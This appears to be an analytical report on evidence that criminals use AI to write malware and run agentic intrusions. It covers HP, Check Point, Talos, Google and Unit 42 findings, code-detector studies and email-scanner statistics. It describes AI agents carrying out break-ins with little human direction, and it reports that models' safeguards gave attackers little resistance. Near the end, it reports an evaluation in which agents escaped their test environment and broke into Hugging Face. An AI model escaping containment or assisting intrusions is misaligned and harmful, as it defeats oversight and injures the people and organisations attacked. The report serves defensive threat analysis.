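AI coding assistants tend to produce code like this because the people who ask for it usually want to understand and change it. Criminals have reason to leave out helpful comments, which save malware analysts work. "Genuine code comments in malware are rare," HP's researchers wrote in a 2024 report quoted in Security Affairs' *A generative artificial intelligence malware used in phishing attacks*.

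A large number of comments in a script points to AI only if they explain what the code does, because criminals also write junk comments. In June 2026 HP Wolf Security described a script that delivered GuLoader, a program that downloads other malware. Its author had padded it with comments, probably to confuse scanners and slow analysts down.

### A kit with instructions

Reutsky also reports a rival explanation, that the attackers bought the script with operator instructions built in. This accounts for most of the same signs. A seller whose customers must each add their own download address will label the line where it goes, lay the script out as a template and keep it readable. The attackers seem to have bought the .NET loader that came next in the chain, so they may well have bought the script too. The lack of obfuscation is weak evidence either way, because a careless buyer or a careless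 user of an AI assistant could have skipped that step.

Both explanations could be true, since the seller may have used a model to write the script. In that case, the people who sent the fake invoices may never have used AI themselves, and a kit written by a person would have saved them just as much work. It's also possible that a person wrote the code and asked a model only to tidy it up and add comments.

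### HP's other attributions

HP had attributed malware to AI on similar grounds before. SecurityWeek's *AI-Generated Malware Found in the Wild* reports that in June 2024 the company caught an invoice-themed phishing email with an encrypted attachment. The researchers looked more closely because the attacker had put the decryption key inside the attachment, which is unusual. They found a script in VBScript, another Windows scripting language, that installed the free trojan AsyncRAT. The script was neatly structured and written in French, with a comment on every important command.

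In its press release that September, HP (2024) called the structure, the comments and the French names for functions and variables "strong indications" of generative AI. The French names are weak evidence, because the campaign targeted French speakers and a French-speaking criminal might well choose such names without AI.

HP's researchers also had their own AI tool write a script, and the result had a very similar structure and similar comments. SecurityWeek reports that this was not absolute proof but left the researchers confident. The test shows that a model can produce such a script, but it doesn't show how often people write one without AI.

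Holland, who worked on the case, pointed out that the attack required little skill. The payload was free, the attacker needed only one server, and the malware was basic. That fits a newcomer who asked a model for a script and didn't know to remove the comments, though newcomers also buy and copy scripts. SecurityWeek adds that without the comments it would have been almost impossible to tell whether AI was involved, and that more experienced criminals probably wouldn't leave such clues. If so, HP's method mostly finds careless users of AI.

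A case in the June 2026 report may be stronger. In early January HP's software stopped a Python script called "Crypto Wallet Finder App", a supposed tool for finding lost cryptocurrency wallets. The script stole wallets, browser passwords and photos, and sent everything to the attacker through the chat service Discord. HP Wolf Security judged the code's structure, naming patterns and many emojis to be "consistent with code produced or heavily modified through AI assistance".

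The emojis are harder to explain as instructions for a buyer. Few programmers type them, but some models put them throughout the messages a program displays. The script was also the payload itself, not just a step towards delivering one. But HP found projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used the same lure to spread other password stealers. Criminals were copying at least the lure from each other, so whoever distributed this stealer may not have been the person who used the AI.

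*Fake AI-themed documents used to spread malware*, a notice from Azerbaijan's government computer emergency response team, draws a more cautious conclusion from similar clues in another AsyncRAT campaign. The PowerShell scripts in that campaign had Chinese variable names, an unedited Chinese comment and one random emoji. The notice suggests that people may have designed the attack and could have used AI to speed up the work.

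HP doesn't attribute every oddity in a script to AI. The June report also describes a PowerShell script that logged each installation step in detail, and HP's researchers suggested that somebody had added the logging for testing and forgotten to remove it. Other analysts have treated detailed logging as a sign of AI, including in the best-documented case so far.

### VoidLink, the team that was one person

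VoidLink is a large set of tools for secretly controlling Linux servers, especially in the cloud. Check Point Research, part of the security company Check Point, found early samples in December 2025. Its report *Unveiling VoidLink*, published on 13 January 2026, credits "developers" with a high level of expertise in several programming languages and does not mention AI.

A week later the company revised its account. The developer had left a folder on a server open to anyone who found it. It held VoidLink's source code, planning documents and files that TRAE, an AI programming tool, had saved automatically, including parts of the developer's original instructions. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes a plan for three teams working for 20 weeks, later extended to 30. But the earliest plan was dated 27 November 2025, and by 4 December VoidLink worked and had more than 88,000 lines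 of code. Check Point concluded that an AI model had made up the teams and written almost everything, probably under one person's direction.

Check Point's researchers had two further reasons for this. The source code followed the coding rules in the plan so closely that they saw little room for doubt. Also, when they gave the plan to a model in the same programming tool, the model began to produce code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content. This test was better than HP's in 2024 because Check Point had the developer's own specifications.

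Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) says the AI involvement was "invisible" until the developer's mistake exposed it, and advises analysts to assume AI involvement by default.

On 16 January, four days before Check Point published the leaked plans, the security company Sysdig estimated from the code a 70–80% probability that VoidLink's developer had AI help. Its *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026) cites debugging messages in perfectly uniform format, the placeholder name "John Doe", templates that filled in every possible field, and the label "v3" on everything.

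Sysdig was right that AI was involved but seems to have underestimated how much it did. Its researchers thought the developer had used AI for routine code and designed the architecture himself, but the leaked files show that a model also did much of the planning. The researchers also took the precise, natural Chinese comments in the code as evidence of a human expert. The planning files were in Chinese too, so the model could have written those comments.

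In *VoidLink*, an analysis for the security company Ontinue, Downing found "Phase X:" labels and detailed logging in the finished program and called them strong indicators of an AI coding agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Malware Exhibits Multi-Cloud Capabilities and AI Code* dates that analysis to 9 February, almost three weeks after Check Point had published the answer. Sysdig's estimate deserves more weight because its researchers made it before Check Point published.

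VoidLink is a reason not to rule out AI just because code looks professional, but it doesn't make a heavily commented PowerShell script any more likely to be AI-written. Assuming AI from the start, as Check Point advises, is sensible for a company deciding what its attackers might be capable of, but it doesn't help an analyst work out who wrote a particular script.

### How well can anyone recognise AI-written code?

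Computer scientists have built many programs to tell AI-written code from human code. Most work much better on the kind of code they were trained on than on other code.

In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) assembled two million code samples in nine programming languages, including AI-written samples from 77 models. In one test, they trained detectors on short Python, Java and C++ solutions to programming problems and scored the detectors by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives human and AI code equal weight. The detectors averaged 0.63 on new code of the same kind and 0.42 on code in unfamiliar languages. On unfamiliar kinds of program, such as research code, they averaged about 0.20, even in languages used in training. Random guessing scored 0.46 on the test as a whole.

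Some human-written files were misclassified by every detector, but no AI-written file was. Orel and colleagues read those human-written files and found no verbose comments, boilerplate or other typical AI traits. The detectors had apparently learned what ordinary human code looked like and treated anything else as AI. Malicious PowerShell would be hard for them to classify, since PowerShell isn't one of the nine languages and malware doesn't look much like the answer to a programming exercise.

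Others have found the same bias. *Droid* (2025), which presents an earlier collection of code samples, reports that two existing detectors struggled to recognise human-written code. Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, tested three dedicated detectors. Two had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than chance, because they labelled almost everything as AI. General-purpose AI models did better at judging the code, but their reliability varied with the model used as judge, the prompt and the model that had written the code. Djire also warns that a detector that works on one generation of models may fail on the next.

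*From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. The researchers trained one copy of a small model on human code and another on AI code, then measured which copy predicted each piece of a file better. They tested this method on 2,541 human files and 11,773 files that a model had written or altered. When set to wrongly flag only 1% of the human files, the best versions of the detector caught about 48% of the AI files. They did much better when a model had written the whole file than when it had filled gaps in someone else's code.

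Xu and colleagues then ran the detector on 19,445 files from projects that began before 2022, when very few programmers had AI help. It wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of them, but the rate was about ten times as high for the programming language where it did worst. Without retraining, the detector caught only about 16% of the AI code in Orel and colleagues' samples at the same 1% setting.

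In one of their experiments, removing the comments from the files reduced the share of AI-written files that one version caught from 47.1% to 21.4%. So HP's researchers were right to pay attention to comments, which provide much of the evidence, though a criminal can delete them in a few seconds.

Some traces of a model's style survive. For *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025), researchers collected 50,000 JavaScript programs from 20 models and trained a classifier to name the model behind each one. It was right 88.5% of the time with all 20 models and 95.8% with five, and it still worked after the researchers removed the comments and heavily altered the code. The classifier only had to tell models apart, which is a different task from telling AI from people. Such a classifier might help an investigator who already knew that a script was AI-written decide which AI company to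 ask about it. Orel and colleagues got far worse results when they tried to identify families of models from more varied code.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 malicious scripts and AI wrote 300 of them. Suppose also that the signs HP describes appear in 80% of the AI-written scripts and 20% of the others. These numbers are invented, because nobody has published the real ones for malware.

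The analyst will find the signs in 240 AI-written scripts and in 140 of the 700 that people wrote, so AI wrote 63% of the 380 scripts with the signs. If the signs appeared in only 5% of the human-written scripts, there would be 35 false alarms instead of 140, and AI would have written 87% of the scripts with the signs.

| Scripts that AI wrote | AI-written scripts with the signs | Human-written scripts with the signs | Chance that a script with the signs is AI-written |
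|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| 30% | 80% | 5% | 87% |
| 30% | 80% | 50% | 41% |
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 31% |

The third row shows how the result could change if most of the human-written scripts came from kits, whose sellers have good reason to write comments. The last row shows how much the result depends on the analyst's starting assumption about how common AI-written malware is.

HP's 2024 test helps fill in the second column by showing that a model readily produces code of this kind. For the third column, which matters just as much, HP has offered only the observation that genuine comments are rare. If they are as rare as its researchers think, AI probably had a part in the invoice script. But the shared loader is a reason to suspect that the script came from a kit, and the signs may not be rare among scripts from kits.

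AI may also have written a script that lacks the signs. With the first row's numbers, 620 scripts would lack them, and AI would have written 60 of those, or about 10%. If criminals learned to remove the comments, that share would rise.

A good detector could improve on these odds. If Xu and colleagues' method caught 48% of the AI-written scripts and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about 95% of the scripts it flagged would be AI-written. At a false-positive rate of 7%, roughly what they found in the programming language where it did worst, that share would fall to about 75%. Nobody knows what the false-positive rate would be for malicious PowerShell.

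### How the claim hardened

HP's researchers were cautious in the March report. They referred to "vibe coding" traits and, as quoted by MSSP Alert, said only that attackers "seem to be" copying legitimate development practices such as AI-assisted scripting.

HP's press release was more strongly worded. It opened with "strong indications" that attackers are using AI, the phrase HP had used in 2024, then stated as fact that they use it to generate infection scripts. The news sites dropped the hedge. Digital IT News ran the headline *HP Threat Insights Report Shows AI Attacks Evade Defenses*, and IT-Online wrote that HP's report "says that attackers are using AI".

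HP suspected AI only in the scripts that delivered the malware, but The Guardian Nigeria called the malware itself AI-built in its headline, *Cybercriminals deploy AI-built malware in new attack wave*. ITPro instead reported that AI was used for the invoice PDF, at the other end of the attack chain.

None of these changes is large, and most come from shortening sentences. But a reader who saw only the headlines would have come away with a different claim from the one HP's researchers made.

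Claims that AI wrote the scripts can become more confident even within HP's own documents. The body of the June 2026 report says the wallet stealer's features "suggest" AI and are "consistent with" it, while HP Wolf Security's web page for the same report calls the scripts "likely vibe-coded". The wording also became firmer in 2024, when scripts "believed to have been written" with AI's help became AI-generated malware in a SecurityWeek headline, though the article itself was much more careful.

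### What would settle it

The best evidence that AI wrote a script would be a record of someone asking a model for it. The company that runs the model may have one, as Anthropic did for its extortion case, and investigators sometimes obtain prompt logs, as Cisco's Talos researchers did. Such records can also show how much the person asked for and how much the model contributed, which is very hard to work out from the finished code.

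The next best evidence comes from the attacker's own files and machines. Check Point had VoidLink's open folder, and Sophos (2026) had the attacker's device in its May case, which it describes as unusual. Rapid7 traced an alert about one suspicious file to an exposed server, where an attacker had been using generative AI to package lures and test ways of delivering malware. Files like these can tie a model to particular code, but investigators get them only when criminals make mistakes, so these cases aren't a fair sample of criminals.

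Finding the invoice script for sale on a hacking forum would show that the attackers could have bought it, but not whether the seller had used AI. The date could matter more, because a copy from before 2022 would make it very unlikely that AI wrote the script.

Getting a model to write something similar is weaker evidence, because models can also imitate human code. The reliability of a detector's verdict depends on its error rate on similar scripts, and nobody has published an error rate for malicious PowerShell. An analyst's impression of the style is the weakest evidence. It can be right, as Sysdig's was, but Sysdig had much more code to study and gave a probability for its conclusion.

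HP could improve its evidence without catching the attackers. If it still has malicious scripts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, its researchers could count how many contain clear, helpful comments and use that measured figure in the third column of the table.

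## Does AI make attackers faster, or also more capable?

Holland's remark that attackers aren't using AI "to raise the bar" is about quality, and it could be wrong in two ways. AI might let a criminal do something he couldn't have done himself, such as writing a working exploit when he can barely program. Or it might produce an attack that nobody had managed before. Security companies often point out that the AI-assisted attacks they have seen used familiar techniques. Those attacks weren't new, but some of the criminals behind them may have been unable to carry them out without AI.

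### Why worse campaigns can pay

An attacker might accept worse malware if AI lets him build it faster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a criminal works 40 hours a week and needs 10 hours to build a campaign. He sends out four a week, and each infects 10 PCs, for a total of 40 infections. Then an AI model cuts the building time to 2 hours, and he sends out twenty. The new campaigns are sloppier and infect only 5 PCs each, but he now gets 100 infections a week. He comes out ahead as long as each campaign infects more than a fifth as many PCs as before.

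The example assumes that the attacker spends all his time building. A real attacker also has to find somewhere to host the download, send the emails, and use or sell the stolen passwords. The table adds some hours of this work to each campaign and keeps everything else the same.

| Other work per campaign | Campaigns a week, before and after AI | Infections a week, before and after AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
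| None | 4 and 20 | 40 and 100 | 2.5 times as many |
| 2 hours | 3.3 and 10 | 33 and 50 | 1.5 times as many |
| 6 hours | 2.5 and 5 | 25 and 25 | None |
| 10 hours | 2 and 3.3 | 20 and 17 | About a sixth fewer |

If the other work takes six hours, the extra campaigns only make up for the lower success rate, and if it takes ten, the criminal would have done better to keep working by hand.

The example also assumes that the extra campaigns reach new victims and that the twentieth fake invoice of the week fools people as readily as the first. But the halved success rate may be too low, because a script that only downloads another file is easy to write, and a model can probably write one as well as most criminals can.

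Flat-pack components complicate the argument more, because they had already cut building time for many attackers. A criminal who can assemble a campaign from bought parts in three hours would go from about 13 campaigns a week to 20 if AI saved him another hour, which isn't enough to make up for a halved success rate. Holland's economics make sense, but it isn't clear how much of the saving comes from AI. AI would matter much more if it also took over the other work.

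### What attackers' own records show

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group, published a study of what attackers had asked AI tools to do. Programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini keep a log of the user's prompts on the computer where they run. Talos obtained these logs because the attackers had exposed them online by mistake, Nick Biasini of Talos explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Some of the material was long conversations. In other cases Talos had the standing instructions an attacker had written for a model, along with the tools and the stolen data.

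Talos sorted the activity into three kinds: using AI to write malicious programs as a software engineer would, to run criminal operations on a larger scale, and to look for vulnerabilities. Some of the people looking for vulnerabilities wanted bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws in their software.

The least skilled of the software builders wanted a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. He seems to have already controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but he barely knew how to program. He used a model to build a basic tool, and then depended on the model for every repair.

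Another user ran a system that sent bulk email to old addresses, drawn from lists with tens of millions of entries, to find out which still worked. Talos rates him as an experienced mail operator but a fairly weak programmer, and his instructions were sometimes as short as "u do it". The model built and ran the system for him, but did it badly. The digital signatures that let email providers verify a sender failed throughout the period the logs cover, so Gmail began limiting his messages. The model spent much of the sessions fixing problems its own earlier changes had caused. Talos still concluded that AI had significantly extended his reach.

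A French speaker started with published code for attacking React2Shell, a critical flaw in widely used web software, and used AI to turn that code into a system for collecting passwords and other secrets. Talos found wrong labels, duplicated code and broken features in the system. His target list had 9,180 entries, and the recovered files held data from 54 victims, or about 0.6% of the list. As in the invented example, a success rate that low hardly matters when a machine is working through the list.

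AI did more of the work in some of the other operations. A Spanish speaker set up an agent with its own memory and standing instructions, and had it probe small apps that run inside Telegram. In at least one case the agent copied a database of more than 1,300 users. The operation also rebuilt a victim's entire app under another name, with a separate program for managing it.

Hephaestus, the most advanced system in the study, is a toolkit that divides an attack among more than a dozen specialised agents. It could go from scouting a target to establishing lasting access without human intervention. Talos found that its operators had succeeded several times, mainly in Southeast Asia.

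The vulnerability hunters differed just as widely. One, apparently a legitimate researcher, produced more than 40 findings, each with evidence and a draft report. Another asked for critical bugs of every kind at once, told the model to "be creative" and was disappointed with the results. A Brazilian user's model tried about 1.9 million passwords on one site, and none worked. A model working for a Chinese speaker took more than 4,200 actions over two very long sessions. It found recordings from live camera services that it could open without an account, but it repeatedly failed to take over a server.

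Talos concluded that people's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Novices built working tools that did little and that they couldn't improve, while skilled users built things that surprised Talos's researchers. Axios adds that experienced hackers benefited from automating the search for unknown flaws, while novices struggled to get beyond building their tools. Talos also found that the models' built-in safeguards gave little protection overall.

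These cases don't fit neatly with "faster but not more capable". The man with the televisions could not have written his tool himself, so he gained an ability, although a shallow one. The people behind Hephaestus could presumably have broken into networks anyway, but they gained the option of leaving the work to run unattended, which may be worth more to a criminal than a novice's first program.

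Talos doesn't say how many logs or attackers it found, and it chose its cases to show the range, so they don't show how common each kind is. People who leave their files open to the internet are probably more careless than most, and some of the bug hunters may have had permission. The logs also don't show what a person would have managed without AI. One Turkish-speaking criminal, who at his peak had 582 hijacked machines mining cryptocurrency, used AI constantly to look after his servers. But Talos notes that the recovered conversations don't connect AI with the making of his mining tools.

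### When agents run the intrusion

The reports from the second half of 2026 increasingly cover agentic attacks, in which AI does much of the work that the table above counts as "other".

The September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one of the clearest cases. An attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud account gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of instructions. In less than six hours, the system planned, built and ran a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and keys belonging to others. Its agents managed the scanning and fixed errors as they arose. According to CyberInsider, Google's researchers thought the operation's speed and independence were significant, but saw no new hacking technique in it. The report draws on Mandiant's investigations, Google's tracking of particular groups and detections on Google's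 own platforms. This gives it a much wider view than HP's, though it is still a selection of notable cases.

The six-hour campaign is good evidence that AI lets attackers work faster and at larger scale, but whether it shows that AI also makes them more capable depends on who ran it. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* attributes it to TeamPCP, a group that Google has linked to large attacks on software suppliers. CyberInsider and Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, don't name the attacker. If TeamPCP ran the campaign, Google saw capable people working faster, but if the attacker was a newcomer, one person may have done what used to take a team.

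Google also reported that a Chinese espionage group tried and failed to design an agent that would examine a target and decide what to do next. Google had not seen anyone run a fully automated system that finds zero-days (flaws for which no fix exists yet) and uses them against real targets.

By November Google was more alarmed. *Google* (Mancini, 2026), a story for The Hill, quotes the company's announcement that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Attackers now had AI systems that monitored software updates, worked out which flaw each one fixed and built an attack on it, all without human involvement. This doesn't contradict what Google had said in September, because a flaw that an update already fixes is no longer a zero-day. The victims would be people who hadn't installed the update yet, and they would have less time to do it. John Hultquist, chief analyst of the Google group,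 said the attacks don't rely on "groundbreaking methods" but exploit unfixed problems much faster and on a much larger scale.

Google's best evidence that AI gives attackers new abilities is a zero-day exploit covered in the May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's tracker. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the exploit as the first that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that by finding the exploit first. Skilled specialists have usually developed zero-day exploits, so a criminal who can get one from a model has become more capable as well as faster. But this is a single case, and AI's role in it is uncertain because it is hard to tell who or what wrote a piece of code.

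Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has published the most detailed measurements of AI agents carrying out attacks. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which autonomous agents used standard tools to break into several kinds of system. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than ten such campaigns between July and September 2026, against targets in government, logistics, manufacturing, education and other sectors. In each campaign, the attacker used a vulnerable web application to plant a web shell, a small program that gives remote control of a web server, and then handed over to an agent.

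In one of these attacks, the agent was active for 140 minutes over two days and ran about 800 different commands, or roughly one every ten seconds. When a person was in control, Unit 42 measured a median gap of 23.9 seconds between commands. An average and a median aren't strictly comparable, but the agent seems to have worked two or three times as fast as a person, which is less dramatic than "machine speed" suggests. Attackers probably benefit more from being able to start several agents that don't tire. Another campaign lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands, but an agent that is stuck can also run many commands, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean it made progress.

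As Faisal points out, the agents left section headers and comments about their reasoning in their scripts. HP's researchers had relied on similar clues, but Unit 42 could also see how the operator behaved during the attack.

A second Unit 42 report from the same month, *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), is harder to classify. It concerns attackers who used Cairn, an open-source framework for AI agents. Although the title calls the AI autonomous, people ran the operations. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) counts 25 operations in August and September against at least 19 organisations. The attackers got in or retrieved data at 10 of these organisations. This apparently high success rate is uncertain because Unit 42 couldn't match every operation to a target. There is also no record of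 how the same people did without AI.

With a framework like Cairn, an attacker no longer has to know how to build a team of agents. In October, Google and Mandiant published advice on defending against attackers who use similar ready-made systems (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *ARTEX and Friends*, 2026). If such frameworks spread as the archive.org loader did, agentic attacks could also become flat-pack products, and the gap that Talos found between novices and skilled users might narrow.

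Unit 42's other cases also involve old methods. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who breached a company's network within hours. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* reports that the attack involved more than 50 known techniques, none especially new. The investigators found signs of several agents working in parallel. While negotiating the ransom, the attacker also claimed to have used leading AI models, but that claim may have been meant to frighten the company into paying.

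In another investigation, Unit 42 found an agent that had switched to more valuable vulnerabilities based on its own research. The agent also started a file server that exposed its operator's files to the researchers. Unit 42 judged that the campaign had done little damage but the agent could carry out an attack from beginning to end.

Kapko (2026), in *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, reports that Unit 42 had concluded by August that attackers now have the advantage over defenders. Its cases support the claim that attackers have become faster, but they are much weaker evidence on whether defenders lose more often, because Unit 42 investigates break-ins that have already happened.

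### Counting attacks and timing them

Case studies can't show how typical agentic attacks are. In a broader report on the first half of 2026, Recorded Future found that AI mostly added to existing methods. The company grades malware by how much it depends on AI, and most of what it saw was in the three lowest grades (experimentation, adoption and optimisation), where AI helps with particular tasks and people run the operation.

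One of its examples is PromptSpy, an Android program that the security company ESET discovered. PromptSpy uses Google's Gemini model to interpret what is on the phone's screen and generate step-by-step instructions for staying installed. This is a new function, though a narrow one, because phones have different menus and a fixed script would need separate instructions for each.

Recorded Future also counted 215 software vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in those six months, up 34% from 161 a year earlier. This suggests more activity, but the company doesn't attribute the increase to AI. It points out that attackers still have to find a flaw worth using and turn it into a reliable attack. The supply of flaws is growing, though. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser after testing it with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 22 after an earlier test with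 an older model. The newer model was more capable, since it found flaws that the older one had missed, and defenders had it before attackers did.

CrowdStrike (2026), a security company that tracks more than 290 named groups, announced in August that AI was "embedded across modern adversary operations". Its figures are mostly about time. For vulnerabilities with published demonstration code, 88% of the exploitation CrowdStrike observed took place within 48 hours of the code's release. The announcement has no figure for an earlier year, so it doesn't show that attackers have sped up, let alone that AI is the reason.

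CrowdStrike's figure and Recorded Future's median of 31 days from a vulnerability's disclosure to its exploitation can both be right, because attackers move very quickly on some new flaws and keep using old ones for years. Recorded Future counted every exploited vulnerability, including some from 2020 or earlier, and measured from disclosure. CrowdStrike counted only vulnerabilities with published attack code and measured from when the code appeared.

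CrowdStrike also reports that alerts set off by AI agents grew 2.5 times as fast as those set off by people. That could mean more attacks by agents, or more companies using their own agents, which sometimes do things that look suspicious. CrowdStrike doesn't separate the two in its announcement.

A better way to measure attackers' speed is to compare how long the same task takes them over time. Digitalisation World's *Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 750 incidents in 50 countries, in which the time attackers took to steal data fell from five hours to about 72 minutes. The report says only that AI may have contributed to the drop.

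### How far HP's picture still holds

HP's account fits other evidence from the period it covers. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on the same three months, October to December 2025, and found that attackers had achieved "productivity gains" in researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. Google also tracks government hackers, who rarely reach HP's customers through email attachments, so its agreement lends HP's account some support. There were exceptions even then, including VoidLink, which one person seems to have built with AI during that quarter.

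Holland spoke of many attackers, not all, and Sure Click wouldn't normally record intrusions that begin with holes in web applications, as those Unit 42 describes did. HP could therefore have kept seeing the same low-effort scripts throughout 2026 while other attackers changed their methods completely. Its data were not suited to studying skilled attackers, so it would be unfair to blame Holland for missing them.

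His picture probably still holds for mass-market malware. XWorm was among the ten malware families Recorded Future received most often in the first half of 2026, as it had been a year earlier. Criminals who can make a living from old malware have little reason to learn to direct a team of AI agents.

"Not raising the bar" is out of date as a description of attackers in general. A small group can now have agents carry out most of an intrusion, and Google has found at least one zero-day exploit that a model probably helped to create. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No criminal directed them, but Talos and Recorded Future both take the incident as proof that models can find and exploit flaws with little human help. Criminal attacks that use a technique nobody has seen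 before are still rare, but an organisation with an unpatched web server is vulnerable to the known ones.

### What would separate more attacks from better ones

Most of these reports count attacks that succeeded or that somebody noticed. To tell whether attacks are getting better, researchers also need to know how many failed. If AI only adds to the number of attacks, the share that succeeds should stay level or fall, as in the invented example. If it makes attacks better, that share should rise, or attackers should get into well-defended organisations that used to keep them out. Unit 42 does give a share, 10 organisations out of at least 19, but researchers would need an equivalent figure from before the attackers had AI to compare it with.

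Following the same attackers over time would also help. Talos has records of what some attackers did with AI. If investigators could match a few of those attackers to earlier operations, they would see whether the attackers now finish the same jobs sooner or take on jobs they used to avoid.

Researchers could answer the question more directly with an experiment in which volunteers of known skill try to break into a practice network and a randomly chosen half get an AI model. AI would have made attackers faster if the experts who had it finished sooner than those who didn't, and more capable if beginners finished only when they had it. Many studies of real attacks can't make this comparison, and it is getting harder. Hultquist, quoted in *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* (Woollacott, 2026), thinks it is safe to assume that every attacker now uses AI in some way. If he is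 right, researchers no longer have any attackers without AI to compare the others with.

HP could use data it already collects to test Holland's claim that attackers are trading quality for speed. It could publish the number of separate campaigns it sees each quarter and how many PCs each one reaches, adjusted for the number of customers who share their data. If Holland is right, the number of campaigns should be rising while the typical campaign reaches no more PCs than before.

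## Do AI-assisted attacks get past defences more often?

A criminal who sends more attacks will get more through, even if the defences work as well as before. If a company's email scanner misses one malicious message in a thousand, and attackers use AI to send 25,000 of them a year instead of 10,000, about 25 will reach its staff instead of 10. Pratt's claim that detection can't keep up is partly about speed, but it would be much stronger if defences also missed a larger share of the attacks that AI helped to make.

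In a press release carried by Pipeline, HP describes AI-assisted attacks as slipping past company defences. The release's most direct figure on evasion is that at least 14% of the email threats Sure Click identified in the last quarter of 2025 had bypassed one or more email gateway scanners.

### What the 14% counts

HP reports that 14% of the email threats Sure Click caught that quarter had passed at least one email scanner. Email accounted for 58% of all the threats Sure Click caught, so about 8 in every 100 had passed an email scanner. The other 42% came through web browsers or routes such as USB sticks, which email scanners don't check.

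HP doesn't count the other 50 emailed threats as having passed a scanner. This is odd, because companies that buy a product like Sure Click usually scan their email too, so nearly every emailed threat on their PCs should have got past a scanner. Neither HP Wolf Security's report for the first quarter of 2023 nor the June 2026 edition explains this or defines "bypassed".

The early 2023 report gives its figure without the words "at least", but HP had added them by the press release for the following quarter. They are probably the best clue to how HP counts, and they suggest that it includes only the cases where it can tell that a scanner handled the message. If so, the true share could be anywhere between 14% and 100%.

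Some of the 50 may never have gone through a scanner. An employee might open an attachment from personal webmail on a work PC. In a campaign from March 2023, attackers logged in to an employee's Microsoft 365 account and sent infected Word documents to colleagues on an internal mailing list. A filter that checks only mail from outside the company would not have inspected those messages.

Other companies have set up their filters badly. Rao, Liu and several colleagues studied organisations with .edu and .com addresses that use popular cloud-based filtering services, and found that at 80% of them mail could arrive without going through the filter. HP may count such a message as having "bypassed" a scanner, even though the filter never checked it.

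### Why it isn't a miss rate

A scanner's miss rate is the number of malicious messages it lets through divided by the number it receives. HP can't calculate this from Sure Click's data, because the messages the scanner blocks never reach a PC. The table shows how weakly the two measures are related, using three invented companies where Sure Click catches everything the scanner misses.

| | Malicious emails the scanner received | Emails it missed | Other emailed threats on PCs | Share HP would report | Scanner's miss rate |
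|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 10,000 | 14 | 86 | 14% | 0.14% |
| Company B | 200 | 14 | 86 | 14% | 7% |
| Company C | 10,000 | 14 | 43 | 25% | 0.14% |

Company B's scanner is fifty times worse than Company A's, but HP would report the same 14% for both. Company C's scanner is as good as Company A's, and its figure is higher only because fewer threats arrived by other routes.

Even security writers mix the two up. Udinmwen (2026) writes in TechRadar, in *Criminals are using emoji-filled AI-coded scripts to steal crypto wallets*, that 11% of email threats "sailed past gateway scanners", which wrongly implies that scanners let through one malicious email in nine. Reutsky calls the March figure a "14% gateway bypass rate".

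HP publishes a running total of the attachments, web pages and downloads that its customers have opened in isolation, which could serve as a denominator. But the total is only a rough estimate. TechItUpME, covering the last quarter of 2024, puts it at more than 65 billion, while Industry Analysts, covering a quarter six months later, puts it at over 55 billion, even though a running total can't fall. HP's releases also report threats as percentages, not counts, so nobody outside the company can calculate a rate per click.

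Real miss rates can be far lower than 14%. Virus Bulletin, an organisation that tests security products, sends the same stream of email through many filters and counts what each one stops. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) reports that in the test for the third quarter of 2026, Bitdefender's product caught all of the malware and missed 0.03% of the phishing emails. Nine of the ten full products in the public test earned a certification.

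The industry probably performs worse than these results suggest. Half of the products were tested privately, an option that a company has good reason to choose if it expects to do badly. Much of the test email also comes from services that collect spam in bulk, which are unlikely to receive an email written for one particular accountant. But even if ordinary scanners missed a hundred times as many phishing emails as Bitdefender's, they would miss only 3%.

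### What the scanner saw of the AI

The 14% covers all emailed threats, whether or not AI helped write them. HP doesn't give separate figures for AI-assisted attacks. Such figures would be hard to produce because it's uncertain which scripts AI wrote.

In the invoice campaign, the PowerShell script that showed signs of AI never went through the email scanner. If the fake invoice got past a gateway scanner, the script can't have been the reason.

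If the PDF got past the defences, it did so by a method that HP already knew well. HP Wolf Security's *Threat Insights Report Q4 2022*, which covers a quarter that ended only a month after ChatGPT came out, warned that attackers were getting past gateway scanners by putting malicious links in PDF files. It reported 38% more PDF malware than in the previous quarter.

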